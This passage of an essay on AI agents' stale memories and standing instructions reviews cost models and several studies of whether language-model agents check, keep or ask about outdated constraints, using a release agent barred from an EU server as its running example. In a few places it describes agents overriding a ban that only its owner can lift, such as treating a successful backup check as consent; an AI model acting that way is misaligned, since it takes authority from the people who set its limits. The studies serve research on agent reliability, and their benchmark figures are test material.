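The ban and the evidence against it are the same in both columns, so no score attached to the record could produce both answers. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point with a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

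They also add a third option, which is not to act at all. Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.1 and holding the parcel back costs €100. A check costs €5 and gives the right answer nine times in ten. In their model, the best decision then depends on how much a wrong delivery would cost:

| Loss from a wrong delivery | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about €256 | Send without checking |
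| €256 to €7,700 | Check, and send if the check confirms the address |
| Above €7,700 | Hold the parcel back without checking |

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If a wrong delivery costs less than €200, the agent should send the parcel even after a bad result, because the address still has an even chance of being right and the expected loss is below the €100 cost of holding the parcel. If a wrong delivery costs €7,700, the expected loss is €94 even after a good result, because a confirmed address is still wrong 1.2% of the time. That is so close to the cost of holding the parcel that the check isn't worth its €5 cost. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking only up to a point, after which the agent needs a more reliable source or should not act.

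Wang and colleagues built a program that applies this reasoning to each action an agent proposes. In one simulated environment, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. In a second environment, the program let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases.

### What is hard to estimate

The chance that a record is stale grows with time, but how fast depends on what it describes. Wu and colleagues model a fact that stops holding at rate λ and starts holding again at rate μ. If the agent knew the fact to be true at time 0, the chance that it is stale at time t is

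```
q(t)  =  λ/(λ+μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))
```

If a broken backup has about a 10% chance of being repaired each day and a working one has a 1% chance of failing, the note that the backup is broken has a 77% chance of being stale after 17 days. If the daily chance of repair is 2%, the note's chance of being stale is only 27%. Few companies know which repair rate is closer to the truth. The formula also covers only the backup, and the owner may have other reasons for the ban.

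Bad estimates of staleness can make an agent fail more often. When Wu and colleagues replaced their agent's estimates with uncalibrated ones, its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.3%, a bigger drop than removing any other part of the method caused. Checking on a schedule based on typical lifetimes worked well at first, with 68.3% success, but fell to 46.7% when the actual rate of change no longer matched the schedule.

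The loss is no easier to estimate. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured it for three outdated lines from real instruction files. One gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved. With this line, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third, and fixed the bugs just as often. The study detected no extra effort for the other two lines. A loss of two tool calls hardly justifies a check before a single task. But none of the agents corrected the file, so every later session that used the command would need the extra calls again. For a record that the agent uses often, L should include those later losses. A wrong path eventually produces an error, but an outdated ban may produce nothing measurable, as Illingworth's missing papers showed.

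The loss also depends on what the agent would do without the check. If it may retire the record on its own judgement, Wu and colleagues value a check as follows, before adjusting for how often the agent uses the record:

```
value of a check  =  min{ q · ℓ,  (1 − q) · g }
```

Here q is the chance that the record is stale, ℓ is the loss from following a stale record, and g is the loss from dropping one that still holds. A check is worth almost nothing when the agent is almost sure either way. For the EU ban, suppose ℓ is €5,000 and g is €100,000, the damage from a failed deployment without a backup. The value of a check then peaks when q is about 95% and falls to €10 when q is 99.99%. Asking costs €50, so under the formula the agent should deploy without asking when q is 99.99%.

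That is reasonable for a fact but not for a ban that only the owner can lift. An agent without the authority to drop the ban will obey it until it hears from the owner, so the value of asking is q · ℓ, which keeps rising as the agent becomes surer that the ban is obsolete.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied a similar trade-off in how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes while holes appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it thinks again, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Textbooks usually summarise the result as showing that bold agents do better in worlds that change slowly and cautious agents do better in worlds that change fast. In a slow world,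 the cautious agent wastes time reconsidering plans that are still good, while in a fast one, the bold agent keeps heading for holes that have gone.

A later paper, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, complicates this summary. It compares 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could choose between better and worse ways to fill a hole. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate, but its lead was largest at intermediate rates and not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world makes the time saved by not reconsidering more valuable, but also increases the loss from each missed opportunity.

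The strategy Pollack tested had an override that let sufficiently important news interrupt a plan. This seems a sensible model for standing instructions, since it keeps the benefits of a stable plan. The release agent would not reconsider the EU ban every Friday, but a message about the backup would prompt it to consider asking.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge apply the expected-value rule to deciding when to think again. At each step, their agent estimates how much better an action it would find by reconsidering, and does so only if it expects the improvement to outweigh the time lost. This approach outperformed fixed policies in their Tileworld experiments, but the agent knew the statistics of how its world changed, and these stayed constant. An agent in a company doesn't know these statistics, and they vary over time.

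### Which records language models choose to check

An agent that can make only a few checks also has to choose the right records to check. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this choice in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. In the main scenario, a language model acts for a software company and inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to an archived source. It can look up two sources before choosing one of five actions.

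One memory describes a discount that brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points, and ends with a warning not to repeat the discount. According to a new analysis on day 68, the drop in renewals was a measurement error, and discounts are now an approved response to price competition. Nobody updates the memory. On day 76, the agent picks its two checks. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices for the second time, and the agent has to decide how to respond.

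The archive returns the old source along with any newer one that replaces it, so an agent can miss the correction only if it doesn't check that memory. Nakayashiki also ran the scenario with no correction in the archive, and with neutral text in place of the memory's loss and warning.

The main run had 1,800 episodes with six Claude and GPT models. Agents inspected the source in 20.1% of episodes when the memory stated the constraint and in 66.9% when it didn't. Picking two memories at random would have led to the source a third of the time. When the company had withdrawn the constraint, 77.3% of decisions followed the outdated memory.

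All 32 agents that chose to inspect the source made the decision that the current record supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't inspect it. Nakayashiki therefore assigned one of the agent's two checks to the constraint and let the agent choose how to use the other. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the constraint was still valid, the assigned check made almost no difference (149 and 150 correct).

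Further runs gave similar results, including one with ten more models, which brought the total to sixteen:

| Run | Correct with the agent's own two checks | Correct with one check assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Repeat with the conditions in random order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
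| Ten more models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier figures come from a corrected run. In the first version, a contradictory deadline gave agents a reason to avoid the new supplier, and the assigned check raised correct decisions only from 38 to 130.

Models differed widely. With the withdrawn constraint in the main run, Claude Opus 5 never inspected the source in its 25 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19 of 25. The number of checks also mattered a great deal:

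| Checks allowed | Agents that inspected the constraint | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents therefore gave checking the constraint a low priority rather than avoiding it altogether. Nakayashiki's experiments don't establish why. One plausible explanation is that agents use their checks to confirm the plan they already favour. Once an agent accepts a ban, it drops the banned option from its plans and sees no reason to look up the ban's source. In the episodes with the withdrawn constraint, no agent was planning a discount when it chose what to check.

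The assigned check measures how much better agents could do with the same two checks. It isn't a usable policy, because Nakayashiki knew in advance which memory mattered. The software also showed agents the assigned source first, unprompted. That alone doesn't explain the improvement, since agents shown an unrelated source in the same way made only 35 correct decisions out of 150, compared with 24 when they used their own checks.

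A usable alternative to the assigned check worked just as well in one test. Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on a candidate action. The store now had three such memories, only one of them stale, and the instruction didn't identify which. Correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150, compared with 149 for the assigned check in the same store. With two checks, an agent choosing among the three memories at random would have found the stale one two times in three, but agents found it 99.7% of the time. An instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

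Showing the date of the latest source beside every memory didn't help. Three of the six memories had newer sources, and the share of agents that inspected the withdrawn constraint fell from 19.3% to 15.3%, which could be chance. A date shows that a source has changed but not whether the change matters. The prompt may also have weakened the effect by telling agents that the archive would return the original record, which gave them little reason to expect a correction.

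These scenarios can't show how often constraints go stale in real memory stores. If it happens rarely, p is small and leaving a constraint unchecked may be reasonable on average, as Nakayashiki acknowledges. In every scenario, the stale constraint also concerned the most tempting action. If the outdated rule is a less obvious one, an agent told to prefer relevant limits might use all its checks on rules that are still valid. A real store may also hold hundreds of records instead of six.

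The instruction would still be an easy way to improve the release agent. Before deploying to every server, the agent would look up the EU ban first, then the notes that support the deployment.

### Keep, treat as temporary, verify or ask

An agent that doubts a record has to choose how to check it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests whether models can choose between four responses to something they learned earlier. The last column applies the same distinctions to the release agent.

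| Response | When it is right | Example from the test | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The user meant it to last | A user always prefers dark mode, and the agent sets up a new workspace | Publish every Friday |
| Treat as temporary | It applied to one task or period | A user wanted APA style for one report, and the agent writes an unrelated one | "Deploy to every server" |
| Verify | The world may have changed | A restaurant was open tonight, and the agent plans a visit next month | Version 4 passed its security check |
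| Ask the user | Only the user can settle it | "Make it like last time", when several earlier documents fit | Stay off the EU server |

The main test had 70 scenarios. Each model answered under three prompts: one with only the definitions of the four responses, one that added five rules for choosing, and one that added four worked examples. In a fourth condition, the model had to pick a software tool, such as one that writes to memory or asks the user. The table shows the share of correct choices.

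| Model | Definitions | With rules | With examples | Choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 86% | 76% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 84% | 81% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 73% | 71% | 16% |

In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the models recognised a larger share of the cases that called for verification than of the cases that called for a question. When the prompt gave only definitions, Sonnet recognised 89% of the verification cases and 50% of the question cases. But only 12 scenarios called for a question, and three of the 12 differences were statistically significant, none of them for a Claude model.

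A typical error was to answer a question that only the user could answer. When the prompt gave only definitions, Qwen didn't ask the user in any of the 12 cases where it should have. It kept the information as lasting in seven of them and chose to verify it in four. Some models also verified too often. Under the same prompt, more than half of Haiku's choices to verify were wrong. For the EU ban, an agent that verified instead of asking would test the backup and treat a good result as the owner's consent.

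Models did worse when they had to pick a tool. Gemma wrote to memory in 41 of the 70 scenarios, checked a source once and never asked the user. Li and colleagues caution that the tool prompt also differed in its wording and left out the five rules, so the tool format may not explain the worse results. Even so, a model that can name the right response in a test may not choose it when it has to pick a tool.

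The better scores may not reflect careful judgement either. The scenarios fall into seven categories, such as stable preferences and facts that change quickly. Always giving the most common right answer for a scenario's category would score 80%, about the same as Sonnet with definitions only. The models didn't see the categories, but they could have picked up similar patterns.

The test recorded only the model's choice, so it can't show how much harm a wrong choice does. The test's rules favoured a weaker commitment, such as treating an item as temporary, when it was unclear whether to keep it, on the assumption that a wrong lasting record does more damage than an unnecessary question. This default suits preferences and permissions, unless the agent asks so often that the user stops reading its questions. It is a poor default for bans, because an agent that treats "stay off the EU server"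 as temporary may deploy there while the ban still applies.
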